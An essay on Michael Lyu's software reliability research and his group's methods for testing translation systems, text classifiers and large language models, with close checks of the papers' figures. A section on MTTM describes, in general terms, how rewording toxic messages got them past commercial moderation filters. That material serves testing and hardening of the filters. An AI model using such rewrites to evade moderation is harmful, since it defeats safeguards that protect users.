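# Michael R. Lyu's software reliability engineering and the testing of large language models

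## Lyu's work on software reliability and fault tolerance from the 1980s

Software reliability engineering is the practice of measuring how often programs fail, predicting future failure rates, and looking for ways to make failures rarer. It developed in the early 1970s, when researchers adapted the statistics that engineers already used for hardware. Michael R. Lyu has worked in the field since the 1980s. He received his doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1988 under Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of running several versions of a program side by side.

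According to his page at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), Lyu spent two years at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, two as an assistant professor at the University of Iowa, and five in telephone research, at Bellcore from 1992 and Bell Laboratories from 1995, before he moved to Hong Kong. In 1990 he started the International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering, where he later published several of his experiments. He also edited two standard books, *Software Fault Tolerance* (1995) and the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering* (1996). The handbook came with a CD-ROM of failure data from 40 software projects, which was useful because early comparisons of methods in the field had failed for lack of good data.

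### Measuring reliability

In *Software Reliability Theory*, Lyu (2002) distinguishes failures from faults, both of which are called "bugs" in everyday speech. A failure occurs when the user sees that a program has stopped delivering the expected service. A fault is the defect that causes the failure. A program can contain a fault for years without failing, because only certain inputs trigger it.

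Software reliability is the probability that software runs without failure for a stated time under stated conditions of use. Engineers describe those conditions with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of input a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Lyu gives each fault a "fail set", meaning the inputs on which it makes the program fail. The harm a fault does depends on the size of that set and on how often users supply inputs from it, so the same code can be more reliable for some users than for others. For example, if a payroll program miscalculates only for people hired on 29 February, some companies that run it will never see a failure, even though every copy has the fault.

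To put a number on reliability, engineers test a program, note when each failure happens, fix the fault and carry on. If the fixes work, failures come further and further apart. A reliability growth model is a formula that they fit to this record and then extend into the future. The best-known one, which Goel and Okumoto published in 1979 as a smooth version of a model from 1972, is

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

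Here m(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, a is the number expected if testing went on forever, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes failures. If that rate is constant, the chance that a fault has stayed hidden until time t is exp(−bt), so the chance that it has caused a failure by then is 1 − exp(−bt). Multiplying this by a gives m(t). The failure rate at time t is the slope of m(t), ab·exp(−bt).

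Take a = 100 and b = 0.02 per hour. Testing starts with two failures an hour. After 100 hours the testers should have seen about 86 failures, and the rate has dropped to about 0.27 per hour, with some 14 faults still to come. The chance of getting through the next hour without a failure is about 76%; for the next ten hours it is only about 9%. A manager who wants no more than one failure in 20 hours can read off that the program needs another 84 hours of testing. (The hours should be hours of actual computing. Until 1975 modellers used calendar time, and predictions improved when they switched.)

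The formula is exact only if every fault shows up at the same rate. Lyu defends it as a first approximation to any model with a finite number of faults, even when the rates differ, which would help to explain why it has worked on so many projects. The other assumptions are harder to defend. Each repair has to be immediate and perfect, failures have to be independent of one another, and testing has to resemble use. On the last point, Lyu (2007) wrote in *Software Reliability Engineering*, a survey of the field, that testers seldom follow the operational profile. He added that many projects claim 99.999% availability or better, but few can validate it.

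When engineers fit the curve, the estimate of a is sometimes barely above the number of failures already seen, which makes the program look almost free of faults, and sometimes it is infinite. By 2007 there were more than 100 growth models, and they often disagreed about the same data. Lyu and his colleague Nikora were among those who advised engineers to run several models at once and compare their predictions. Before each failure, every model gives a probability distribution for the time of the next one. After the failure, the engineer takes the probability density that one model gave to the actual time, divides it by the density that a second model gave, and multiplies these ratios together as failures accumulate. A product that keeps growing favours the first model. This comparison shows which model has forecast best so far under the testing done so far, but it cannot make up for tests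 that don't resemble actual use.

### N-version programming and the independence dispute

Testing never removes every fault, and much of Lyu's early research was about keeping systems running despite the faults that remain. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions on each input, and a voter selects the majority output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 already used a related design for its slats and flaps. Two separately written programs controlled them, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed by too much.

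Majority voting among several versions of a program is attractive because it can make wrong results much rarer if the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, and the failure of one makes failure of the others no more or less likely. Exactly two versions fail on 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 of inputs, and all three fail on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01. The majority is therefore wrong on about 0.03% of inputs, roughly 34 times less often than a single version. If a tenth of each version's failures instead fall on the same difficult inputs, all three fail together on 0.1% of inputs, and the gain drops from 34-fold to less than ten-fold.

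In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The experimenters then ran a million random inputs through all 27 versions and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million test cases.

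Six of the program versions never failed, and the least reliable was correct on 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were understandable. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent mathematically but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found nothing in the specification to blame for either mistake. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs. They cautioned that they had tested only one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be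 less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it doesn't work.

Avizienis and his former students, including Lyu, objected that this had been casual programming and not N-version programming. They called N-version programming a design paradigm, with strict rules for isolating the teams, a fixed protocol for communication and documentation, and a specification written for the purpose. They pointed to their own flight-control project, in which Avizienis, Lyu and Schütz had obtained six versions in six programming languages. The project removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Later testing and inspection found 11 more, again with one identical pair.

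In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) argued, with some heat, that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. A voter compares outputs, and different faults in different parts of two programs can make both outputs wrong for the same input. The UCLA team had published no failure rates, so nobody could check whether its versions failed independently. A NASA project with 20 versions, developed by a method close to UCLA's, had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. Their argument was the stronger one on this narrow question. The UCLA counts suggest that a disciplined process makes identical faults rare, but they don't measure coincident failures.

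The reply also gives a sense of how much voting still helps when versions do not fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, single versions failed on average on 0.07% of inputs and three-version systems on 0.004%, a rate about 17 times lower. A three-version system whose versions failed independently at the same average rate would have failed on about 0.00015%.

Lyu continued to refine the paradigm through experiments. For *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* (1993), Lyu and He had 40 students in 15 teams write an automatic landing program from a revised version of a real specification. In a much larger project at CUHK in 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates spent twelve weeks on the problem NASA had used in 1985, which was to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have broken. In *An Empirical Study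 on Testing and Fault Tolerance for Software Reliability Engineering* (2003), Lyu, Huang and colleagues reported that very few faults were identical across versions, and took this as support for the method.

In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) ran 100,000 random inputs through all 34 programs, which had already passed about 1,200 acceptance tests. Thirty programs never failed, while the other four contained six faults and failed a total of 4,731 times. Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, and no input caused three to fail.

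The 57 coincident failures are close to the 63 or so that the four versions' failure counts would imply if failures were independent. But versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, when chance would give about eight, and versions 22 and 29 never failed together, when chance would give about 17. The failures were therefore correlated, but the positive and negative correlations happened to cancel in the total. Every coincident failure involved version 34, a badly organised program whose programmers had hard-coded some answers to match particular test cases.

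Cai and colleagues estimated that a three-version system is 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as a single version, which is too high. They divided the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible trios of versions, but each pair of versions belongs to 32 trios, and a pair that fails together makes the vote fail in all of them. With this corrected, the raw counts give about 0.3 failures per 100,000 inputs for a three-version system, compared with 139 for an average single version. That is an improvement of about 450 times, still far larger than in the 1986 experiment.

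It is hard to say how much of this was due to the design paradigm. The NASA versions had produced coincident failures at about 40 times the rate of the CUHK ones. Cai and colleagues credited a tighter protocol, a specification that others had already debugged, and two decades of better programming courses, but their comparison cannot separate the effects of these. The faults that teams made before acceptance are consistent with Knight and Leveson's suspicion that people make mistakes in the same places. Thirteen of the 34 teams got the display mode wrong, in one of the easiest parts of the program. Four forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, a mistake that eleven NASA teams had made 17 years earlier in another programming language and on another continent.

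### Code coverage as a check on testing

Acceptance tests caught those shared mistakes, so the quality of the tests matters a great deal. The usual measure is code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run at least once. Coverage can be counted in blocks of code, in the branches a program takes, or in the ways it uses its variables. At Bellcore, Lyu, Horgan and London (1993) described a tool that measures coverage for C programs in *A Coverage Analysis Tool for the Effectiveness of Software Testing*, and tried it on 12 versions from an N-version project.

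Growth models tend to overestimate reliability, and code coverage offered a way to correct them. Every testing method eventually stops finding new failures. Once testers are repeating much the same tests, the program stops failing because nothing new is being tested, but the fitted curve treats the failure-free hours as improvement. In *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement*, Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001) proposed discounting those hours. If a test neither reaches new code nor causes a failure, they reduce its running time by a factor calculated from how failures have been growing with time and with coverage. All other tests keep their full time. The engineer then fits the ordinary growth model to the adjusted data.

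The correction worked almost perfectly in a simulated program with 1,000 nodes, where at one point it eliminated a 34% overestimate of reliability by the Goel–Okumoto model. On a real antenna-configuration program of about 10,000 lines, it reduced overestimates of 3% to 12% to between zero and 2%. It helped much less on an automatic landing system with 30 natural faults. At its worst, the original model estimated reliability at 0.90 when the true figure was 0.45, and the adjusted model still estimated 0.83. Chen and colleagues wrote that their technique properly corrected the overestimates in the cases studied, but that claim is too generous for the landing system.

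Their method assumes a link between reaching new code and finding faults. Lyu's 2007 survey listed seven studies in favour of such a link and one against, a simulation by Briand and Pfahl, who had asked whether coverage and fault counts might rise together merely because both increase during testing. The 34-team project made it possible to examine the link more closely, because the teams had logged every change to their code. Lyu and colleagues took 21 of the finished versions and reinserted real faults from the logs one at a time, producing 426 faulty programs. They excluded those that failed on the first test. Tests that also increased coverage caught 155 (61.5%) of the remaining 252, though the share ranged from 22% to 95% between versions.

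Cai and Lyu (2005), in *The Effect of Code Coverage on Fault Detection under Different Testing Profiles*, then asked which tests were responsible for the link. For each of the 1,200 tests, they compared how much code it ran with how many faulty programs it exposed. Across all tests, a linear fit on code coverage explained 78% of the variation in faults found. It explained 94% for the 373 tests of exceptional conditions, such as several sensors failing at once, and 4.5% for the 827 tests of normal operation.

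The application partly explains the contrast. Some exceptional conditions make the program skip large calculations, so coverage varies widely among those tests, and a test that skips code cannot expose the faults in it. Normal tests all ran between 48% and 52% of the code, so their coverage differed little. Cai and Lyu recommended using high coverage to choose exceptional tests, but found it a poor predictor of fault detection for normal tests. The normal tests still exposed 371 of the faulty programs, 16 more than the exceptional tests did.

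## Testing translation and text classification software, 2020 to 2022

### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Knight and Leveson could count the failures of their 27 programs because they had a reference program to compare them with. A test oracle is any way to determine whether an output is correct, and the lack of one for a lot of software is called the oracle problem. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two towns on a large map. A tester can easily check that the route exists, but would have to solve the whole problem again by other means to check that no shorter one does.

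*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to find faults without knowing the correct answer. Testers usually set a test aside once a program seems to have passed it, but this method uses such tests to construct new ones. For example, after asking a program for the shortest route from A to B, a tester can ask for the shortest route from B to A. If every road runs both ways, the two routes should be equally long. The tester can also pick a town on the first route and ask for the shortest routes from A to that town and from there to B. Their lengths should add up to the length of the first route. If either check fails, the program has a fault, even though the tester doesn't know how long the shortest route is.

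Metamorphic testing means looking for failures by checking metamorphic relations, which are rules about how outputs should be related when an input changes in a known way. A standard example is sin(π − x) = sin x. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits can still test a sine program by running it on 1.234 and on π − 1.234. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, but both could be wrong even if they agree. For example, a program that returned zero for every input would pass this test but fail a second one, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1.

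N-version programming also judges outputs by comparing them with one another, but it needs several programs for each input. Metamorphic testing needs only one program and several related inputs, so it takes much less work. It cannot detect a mistake that the program makes consistently on all the related inputs, just as a vote in N-version programming cannot correct a mistake that most versions share.

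### Two tests for machine translation

Translation software is hard to test without a method like this because a sentence can have many correct translations, and developers have already used most existing collections of paired translations to train their systems. The systems' behaviour also depends on millions of learned numbers, so testing techniques that examine code help little.

He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, assumed that changing one word in a sentence should not change the grammatical structure of its translation. Their tool hides a noun or an adjective and uses BERT, a language model from Google, to suggest replacements that fit. It sends the original and altered sentences to the translation system, parses the translations, and counts how often each type of grammatical relation occurs in each one. If the differences between the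 counts add up to more than a threshold, the tool reports a possible error.

Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and also translated it correctly with "cute" in place of "smart". With "tall" in place of "smart", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

He and colleagues ran the tool on 200 sentences from CNN articles and checked its reports by hand. With the best-performing version, 64 reports for Google Translate and 70 for Bing Microsoft Translator contained a real error, about 70% of all reports for each system.

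The next method from He, Meister and Su, described in *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020), keeps a phrase the same and changes the text around it. Referential transparency is a term from functional programming, where an expression should have the same value wherever it appears. Their tool extracts a noun phrase from a sentence, has the system translate it alone and inside a longer text, and counts the Chinese characters that appear in the first translation but not in the second. Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly by itself, but its translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant that Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie.

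On the same 200 sentences, this method found 123 faulty translations in Google Translate and 142 in Bing. Those figures are for the strictest setting, in which a single missing character triggers a report. At that setting, the tool made 420 reports across both systems, of which 89 were false and about 79% were correct. When He and colleagues allowed up to two missing characters, it made 122 reports and seven were false, but it lost 216 correct reports.

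Most of the false alarms involved phrases with more than one correct translation. In the sine example, the relation is a theorem, so any violation proves that the program is wrong. But "similar sentences have similar translations" is only usually true, so the tester has to choose a threshold and accept some mistakes on either side of it. He and colleagues also pointed out that methods like their earlier one raised false alarms because BERT sometimes produced sentences with a strange meaning. The newer tool avoids this by taking its phrases from published text.

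They also tried to repair the errors they found. They trained their own translation model, found 42 faulty translations, corrected them by hand, and trained the model further on the corrections. Afterwards it translated 40 of the 42 correctly, and its score on a standard data set barely changed. But they checked the repairs on the same texts they had used for the further training, so it is unclear whether the model got better at similar sentences.

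Lyu is not an author of either paper, but he is connected to them through Pinjia He, whose web page names Lyu as his doctoral supervisor at CUHK. Pinjia He is not the He with whom Lyu ran the 1993 landing experiment. After his doctorate, he worked with Su at ETH Zurich, and he later became an assistant professor at CUHK's sister university in Shenzhen. Lyu doesn't appear to have co-written any other test of translation software. CUHK lists him as an author of a paper on shortcut learning in translation models, but judging by its title, that paper is about how the models learn.

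### AEON and the quality of generated tests

By 2022 Pinjia He was working with Lyu and others at CUHK on the problem of bad test cases. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) asked how many of the tests that existing techniques generate for natural language processing (NLP) software are good, and whether a program could identify the bad ones. Jen-tse Huang was the first author and Lyu the last. AEON stands for "Automatic Evaluation Of NLP test cases".

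They worked with text classifiers, which assign a text one of a few labels. The usual way to test a classifier is to take a text with a known label, replace a word or two, and assume the correct label stays the same. If the classifier's output no longer matches that label, the test reports an error. One technique took the sentence "The result is a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" and replaced "powerful" with "terrible". A classifier that labels the new sentence negative is right, but the test reports an error because the original label was positive.

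Huang and colleagues tested five classifiers built on BERT, each with its own data set. Two judged whether a review was positive or negative. Two judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The fifth judged whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The researchers generated 8,000 test cases using four techniques for changing words, with 400 texts for each technique on each data set. The tests reported errors in 3,262 of these cases, or 40.8%.

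Three of the four techniques come from research on attacking language models, so they search for changes that are likely to make the classifier fail. Ordinary users are unlikely to supply inputs like these in the same proportions, so this error-finding rate is not a failure rate in the sense of Lyu's earlier work.

To find out how many of the reported errors were real, the researchers drew 100 from each data set and recruited 150 people through a crowdsourcing site. All had a university degree and English as their first language. Three people judged each case, rating from 1 to 5 how well the new text kept the original meaning and how natural it sounded. They also did the classifier's task. Two annotators with experience in language research then rechecked the doubtful cases.

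In 44% of the 500 cases, people chose a label that differed from the test's expected label, and Huang and colleagues counted these as false alarms. The meaning had changed in 71% of cases, and 57% of the texts were unnatural. Only 15% had neither problem. The meaning changed more often than the label because many changes don't matter for a particular task. A review is positive whether the writer enjoyed the film "at home" or "at cinema", but the correct answer differs if the task is to decide whether the writer went out to see it.

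The paper's abstract gives the 44% as a share of all generated test cases, but people judged only cases that the tests had reported as errors. If the sample is representative, false alarms made up about 18% of all 8,000 cases. Huang and colleagues also write that only 1,435 cases triggered real errors, but that is 44% of the 3,262 reported cases and therefore the estimated number of false alarms. The number of real errors would be about 1,827.

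The 44% may also be slightly too high. Huang and colleagues define a false alarm as a case in which the classifier was right about the new text, but they counted every case in which people disagreed with the expected label. These criteria are equivalent when there are only two labels, but two of the five data sets have three. In those, the expected label might be "follows", people might choose "contradicts", and the classifier might output "neither". The classifier is then wrong, but the case is still counted as a false alarm.

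A change in meaning can also hide a failure. If a new word reverses the correct label and the classifier keeps the old one, the test passes even though the classifier is wrong. Nobody judged the 4,738 cases that passed, so how often this happened is unknown.

### How AEON scores a test case

AEON scores each test case separately for similarity of meaning and naturalness. To score similarity, it uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends partly on the surrounding words. It then compares the embeddings of the original and new text by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

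A comparison of whole texts can miss an important change, because nearly all the words are the same. Comparing only the changed words doesn't work well either. BERT's embeddings of "accept" and "reject" have a similarity of 0.846, and a list of synonyms might offer "indicted" for "charged" even when the sentence is about charging a phone. AEON therefore also compares small patches of text around each change. The published algorithm takes two words on either side, although a later passage in the paper gives the number as four. The score is

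similarity = 0.1 × lowest patch similarity + 0.2 × average patch similarity + 0.7 × whole-text similarity

When only one word changes, the lowest and average patch similarities are equal, so the patch counts for 30% of the total and the whole text for 70%. If the whole texts have a similarity of 0.95, the patch similarity has to fall below about 0.68 for the total to drop below 0.87, the threshold Huang and colleagues used for reviews. The "terrible" sentence scored 0.58, so AEON rejects it.

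For naturalness, AEON hides each word of the new text in turn and has BERT estimate the probability of that word in the gap. The score is

naturalness = 0.6 × lowest word probability + 0.4 × average word probability

The threshold is 0.21, and the "terrible" sentence just passes with 0.22. Because the lowest probability has so much weight, one unpredictable word can make a good sentence fail. If a surname has a probability close to zero, for instance, the sentence passes only if the average probability of all its words is above 0.525.

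Huang and colleagues intended this score to show how likely real users are to write such a text, so it can serve as a substitute for an operational profile. It is a very rough one because BERT learned its probabilities from books and Wikipedia, while a classifier also has to handle the spelling mistakes and odd grammar in restaurant reviews and questions typed into a website.

### How well the scores work

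Huang and colleagues compared AEON's scores with the human ratings, partly by using the AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case below a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. AEON averaged 0.74 for changes of meaning, better than any of the ten other methods they tried, and 0.63 for naturalness. These results are useful but modest. They also report a correlation of 0.92 between the similarity score and the human ratings, which looks too high for an AUC of 0.74 on the same cases. Averaging the cases in groups first could explain the gap, but they don't describe doing this.

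Four of the ten rival measures were forms of neuron coverage, which adapts code coverage to neural networks. Its basic form is the share of a network's artificial neurons that a test activates. Huang and colleagues cite the 2001 study by Chen, Lyu and Wong as an example of work on code coverage, and write that coverage measures cannot be used directly to detect false alarms. This makes sense for ordinary programs, because a test runs just as much code whether its expected answer is right or wrong.

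Their own results for neural networks are less clear-cut. One version of neuron coverage counts the neurons that are among the most active quarter of their layer for the new text but not for the original. On the Quora questions, it beat AEON on all three measures of agreement with human ratings of meaning, with an AUC of 0.76 against AEON's 0.63. A version based on the least active quarter beat AEON on two of the three. Over all five data sets, the "most active" version had the highest average precision of AEON's rivals, at 0.63, but AEON scored 0.69.

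This doesn't quite contradict what they wrote about coverage. Neuron coverage normally describes a whole set of tests, so Huang and colleagues had to adapt these two versions to single cases. The adapted versions compare how the network responds to two texts, which makes them more like a similarity score than usual coverage. They were much worse than AEON at measuring naturalness.

### Filtering and retraining

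Huang and colleagues then used AEON to filter the 500 judged cases, keeping only those above both thresholds. The share of false alarms fell from 44% to 26.2%. The average rating rose from 2.6 to 3.4 for preserved meaning and from 2.9 to 3.3 for naturalness.

More than a quarter of the remaining reports were still false. Huang and colleagues don't report how many cases the filter kept, which matters because a filter can always reduce false alarms by discarding most of the tests, including the ones that found real errors. They set the similarity thresholds separately for each task, by balancing correct against incorrect rejections, but don't say which data they used. If they used the same 500 cases, the filter would probably do worse on new ones. They have published their code and the raw human judgments, so others could at least find out how many cases the filter kept.

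AEON's similarity score needs the original text as well as the new one, so it cannot be used on a test written from scratch, whereas the naturalness score works on any text. The similarity score suits metamorphic testing, where there is always an original. It can even help when the metamorphic relation requires the meaning to change. The tester then discards the high scores instead of the low ones.

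Developers often train a model on the tests it failed to make it more robust. False alarms then do more harm, because the model learns from texts with wrong labels, such as a review that calls a film "terrible" but is marked as positive. To measure this effect, the researchers generated test cases from a set of movie reviews and collected those that a BERT classifier got wrong. They selected some of these, either at random or by taking the cases that AEON ranked highest, and added them to the training data in amounts from 5% to 25%.

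Adding a few test cases of either kind to the training data made the classifier more accurate and harder to fool with an attack that replaces words. As more were added, the randomly chosen cases soon began to make it worse on both measures. Classifiers trained on AEON's choices did better at every amount. The experiment is good evidence that bad test cases can damage a model, though it covered only one data set and one attack. It did not compare AEON's choices with cases ranked by a simpler similarity score, so the benefit might not depend on AEON's particular formulas.

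## Testing large language models as software, from 2023

AEON dealt only with classifiers, whereas large language models such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answer almost any request in free text. Wenxuan Wang (2024) argued in a CUHK doctoral thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, that these models are software too and "urgently need testing for reliability and safety". Lyu supervised the thesis and co-wrote the papers it was based on. He also co-wrote *BiasAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which treats a chatbot as "a black-box software system", meaning that it tests the chatbot only through its inputs and outputs.

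Wang said that it is hard to decide what to test, because a language model accepts any sentence as input, and hard for a program to identify wrong answers, because the answers vary so much. The second difficulty is the oracle problem again, and it is harder here than in translation.

Developers already had two ways to test their models, and Wang found fault with both. One is to hire people, which is accurate but slow and expensive. OpenAI had outside experts examine GPT-4 for six months before its release, and Meta spent several months on Llama 2. The other is to use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Anyone can rerun a benchmark cheaply, but people have to write it first, and once it is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. This problem, called contamination, may inflate the model's score. Wang instead wrote programs that generate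 new test questions on every run and also work out how to judge the replies.

### Expected answers from facts and logic

FactChecker, one of the programs in the thesis, gets its answers from Wikidata, a public database of more than 100 million items. Wikidata stores facts as triples, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). FactChecker turns a triple into a yes-or-no question, a multiple-choice question or an open one. To produce a question whose answer is "no", it swaps in the capital of another country. It generates an open question only if the database holds a single answer, so it can use "What is the capital of China?" but not "What is the city of China?" It can also join two facts, for example to produce a question about where Michelle Obama's spouse studied.

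Open questions are hard to mark because differently worded answers, such as "Great Britain" and "United Kingdom", may both be right. Wang compared five ways of matching a reply to the stored answer, using 500 replies that people had already marked. The best method caught 97.9% of the wrong replies, but only 78.2% of the replies it marked wrong were actually wrong. ChatGPT, when asked to do the marking, marked no correct replies wrong but missed about a third of the errors.

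Wang put 22,500 questions to each of six models from 2022 and 2023. GPT-4 did best, answering 78.2% correctly, and a small version of Llama 2 did worst, at 55.4%. The thesis gives the overall error rate as 36.9% in one place, which is the average over the six models, and as 45% in another, which is close to Llama 2's error rate alone.

Three annotators looked up 100 of the reported errors online and confirmed 93. This fits what Wang had found about the matching method. Open questions account for about 42% of the reported errors, and if 22% of those are false alarms, 100 reports should contain about nine. Most false alarms are therefore probably in the open questions, where perhaps one report in five is wrong. Wang also acknowledges that Wikidata contains mistakes and gaps, which no matching method can fix.

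Logic gives a cleaner oracle than a database does. *LogicAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the unit test, which checks one small piece of code at a time. It starts from 34 rules of logic and expands them into 208 kinds of question by adding "for all" and "there is at least one", and by pairing premises with wrong conclusions as well as right ones.

One of the rules is universal resolution:

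for all x, P(x) or Q(x)
for all x, not P(x) or R(x)
therefore, for all x, Q(x) or R(x)

The rule is valid because P is either true or false of any given x. If P is true of x, the second line requires R. If P is false of x, the first line requires Q.

LogicAsker makes a question by replacing the letters with phrases from lists. In one case, P became "will climb a mountain", Q became "is a police officer" and R became "is rich". The two premises were that every x will climb a mountain or is a police officer, and that every x will not climb a mountain or is rich. The question was whether it follows that every x is a police officer or is rich, with an instruction to answer yes or no. The rule guarantees that the right answer is "yes", so the program only has to look for that word in the reply. GPT-4 passed 15 of the 25 tests of this kind.

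For questions whose answer is "no", the program negates the conclusion, replaces it with an unrelated statement, or uses a well-known fallacy. The sentences are often absurd. Wang defends this in the thesis, arguing that if the content made sense, a model could guess the answer from common knowledge without following the logic.

Wan and colleagues tested six models on 5,200 questions. Accuracy ranged from 78% for the version of ChatGPT they used to 98% for GPT-4. They then wrote 250 new questions for each model, of the ten kinds on which it had done worst, and accuracy fell to between 10% and 71%. The failure rates of 29% to 90% in the paper's abstract come from this second round. Neither round shows how often the models fail for real users, who may seldom ask questions like these.

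All these scores are for models that their developers replaced long ago. The thesis reports an earlier run in which GPT-4 averaged 93%. In the later run, every model became less accurate as the arguments got longer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99% on one-step arguments to 76% on nine-step ones.

Two annotators checked 520 of the questions. They rejected ten as ungrammatical and eight as ambiguous, but none because the expected answer didn't follow. That is a far better record than AEON reported for tests of text classifiers.

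The wording of the questions could still explain GPT-4's worst result, 52% on a rule called universal generalisation, at least as well as bad reasoning could. The rule goes from P(x) to "for all y, P(y)", which is valid only when x stands for anything at all. A reader who takes x to be one particular thing should answer "no". GPT-4 also scored 52% when the researchers told it to think step by step, and again when they showed it four worked examples.

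### Comparing one answer with another

There is no database in which to look up whether a message is abusive, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, used metamorphic testing on moderation software, which filters out abuse, pornography and malicious advertising. Their metamorphic relation is that if the software flags a message as toxic, it should still flag the message after it is reworded without changing its meaning. Wang's thesis treats such filters as a safeguard for language models, so *MTTM* tests a safeguard around the model rather than the model itself.

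The researchers read 2,000 texts from online platforms and existing collections to find out how people disguise toxic messages. From these they derived eleven relations, for both English and Chinese. Messages rewritten using these relations often got past commercial filters from Google, Baidu and Huawei, as well as two academic ones. Retraining the academic filters on the rewritten messages made them much better at catching such messages, without reducing their accuracy on the original messages.

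Two annotators rated 1,100 of the rewrites, because bad ones would have invalidated these results. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rewrites averaged 4.51 for still being toxic and 4.12 for being something a real user might write.

The 2,000 texts also gave the researchers part of an operational profile. They found deliberate disguise in 121 of 1,476 toxic messages and counted how often each kind occurred. But the main result for each filter is the highest rate that any kind of rewrite achieved against it, not an average weighted by those counts. These rates show that the filters have weak points, but are little help in estimating how much toxic material gets through in ordinary use.

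Members of the group applied the same approach to images in 2023 and then to sound. Lyu is the last author of *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025), by Wang, Wu and colleagues, according to the *Postdoctoral Fellows* page of his laboratory, ARISE Lab. The paper defines a metamorphic relation in almost the same words as Wang's thesis. The method has hardly changed from one medium to the next, though each medium needs its own relations.

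BiasAsker tests chatbots by comparison. Wan and colleagues collected 841 social groups and the properties that social media users had attributed to such groups. The number of properties is 8,110 in the paper and 5,021 in the thesis. The difference is the 3,089 properties that annotators had marked "discard".

The program looks for bias in two ways. To test for what the researchers call absolute bias, it asks the chatbot to compare two groups, for example to say which is smarter. The reply counts as biased if the chatbot agrees with a comparison, picks one of the groups, or explains why one is better. To test for relative bias, the program asks the same question about each group separately and calculates how often the replies favour each one. The score is the variance of those rates. If a chatbot favours one group in 50% of its replies and another in 30%, each rate is 0.1 from the mean of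 0.4, so the variance is 0.01. This measure is close to a metamorphic relation, since it assumes that changing the group should not change the answer.

The researchers tested ten systems, including ChatGPT, GPT-3 and several Chinese phone assistants. They reported the highest rate of absolute bias for Jovi, an assistant from the phone maker Vivo, with 32.83% of questions triggering it. That figure appears to be a mistake. The thesis breaks the results down by seven kinds of group, and Jovi's overall rate cannot exceed its highest group rate, which is 32.47%. Weighting the seven rates by the number of questions reproduces the published overall rates for ChatGPT and GPT-3, but gives about 17% for Jovi. GPT-3 would then have the highest rate, at 25%. ChatGPT had the lowest, at 2.7%.

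GPT-3 also shows that the two measures can differ widely. Its average relative bias was only 0.0032, meaning the rates for different groups typically differed from their average by about six percentage points. A chatbot that agrees with everything would also score high on absolute bias and low on relative bias. BiasAsker asks both whether group A is smarter than group B and whether B is smarter than A, and it counts a yes to each as biased, even though a chatbot that says yes to both favours neither group. The absolute measure therefore partly reflects how readily a chatbot agrees.

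Two of the co-authors labelled 3,000 replies to check the program's marking. The program correctly marked 93% of a sample of 1,300 biased and 1,300 unbiased replies. But most real replies were not biased, which makes false alarms a larger share of its reports. If 20% of replies were biased and the program got 7% of each kind wrong, it would correctly report 186 out of 1,000 replies as biased and wrongly report 56, so 23% of its reports would be false alarms.

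### Generated tests against fixed benchmarks

Wang's argument about cost holds up fairly well. Once built, FactChecker could produce thousands of questions on a new topic with little extra work. People still checked samples of the tests and results, but they didn't have to write every question. BiasAsker saved less work because it relied on a list of properties that annotators had sorted by hand. Four of the ten chatbots also had no API, so the researchers typed in the questions themselves and ran a much smaller test.

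The argument about contamination is weaker, because a model can learn what a certain type of question looks like even when the questions are new and it cannot have memorised them. Wan and colleagues trained ChatGPT on 5,200 LogicAsker questions that they had generated separately from the test, and its score on the test rose from 77.6% to 99.5%. Its score on LogiQA, a benchmark of reading questions that require logical reasoning, rose from 40.6% to 41.0%. Training on only the kinds of question that ChatGPT had done badly on brought the LogiQA score to 41.8%, which is about eight more right answers out of 651 than before training.

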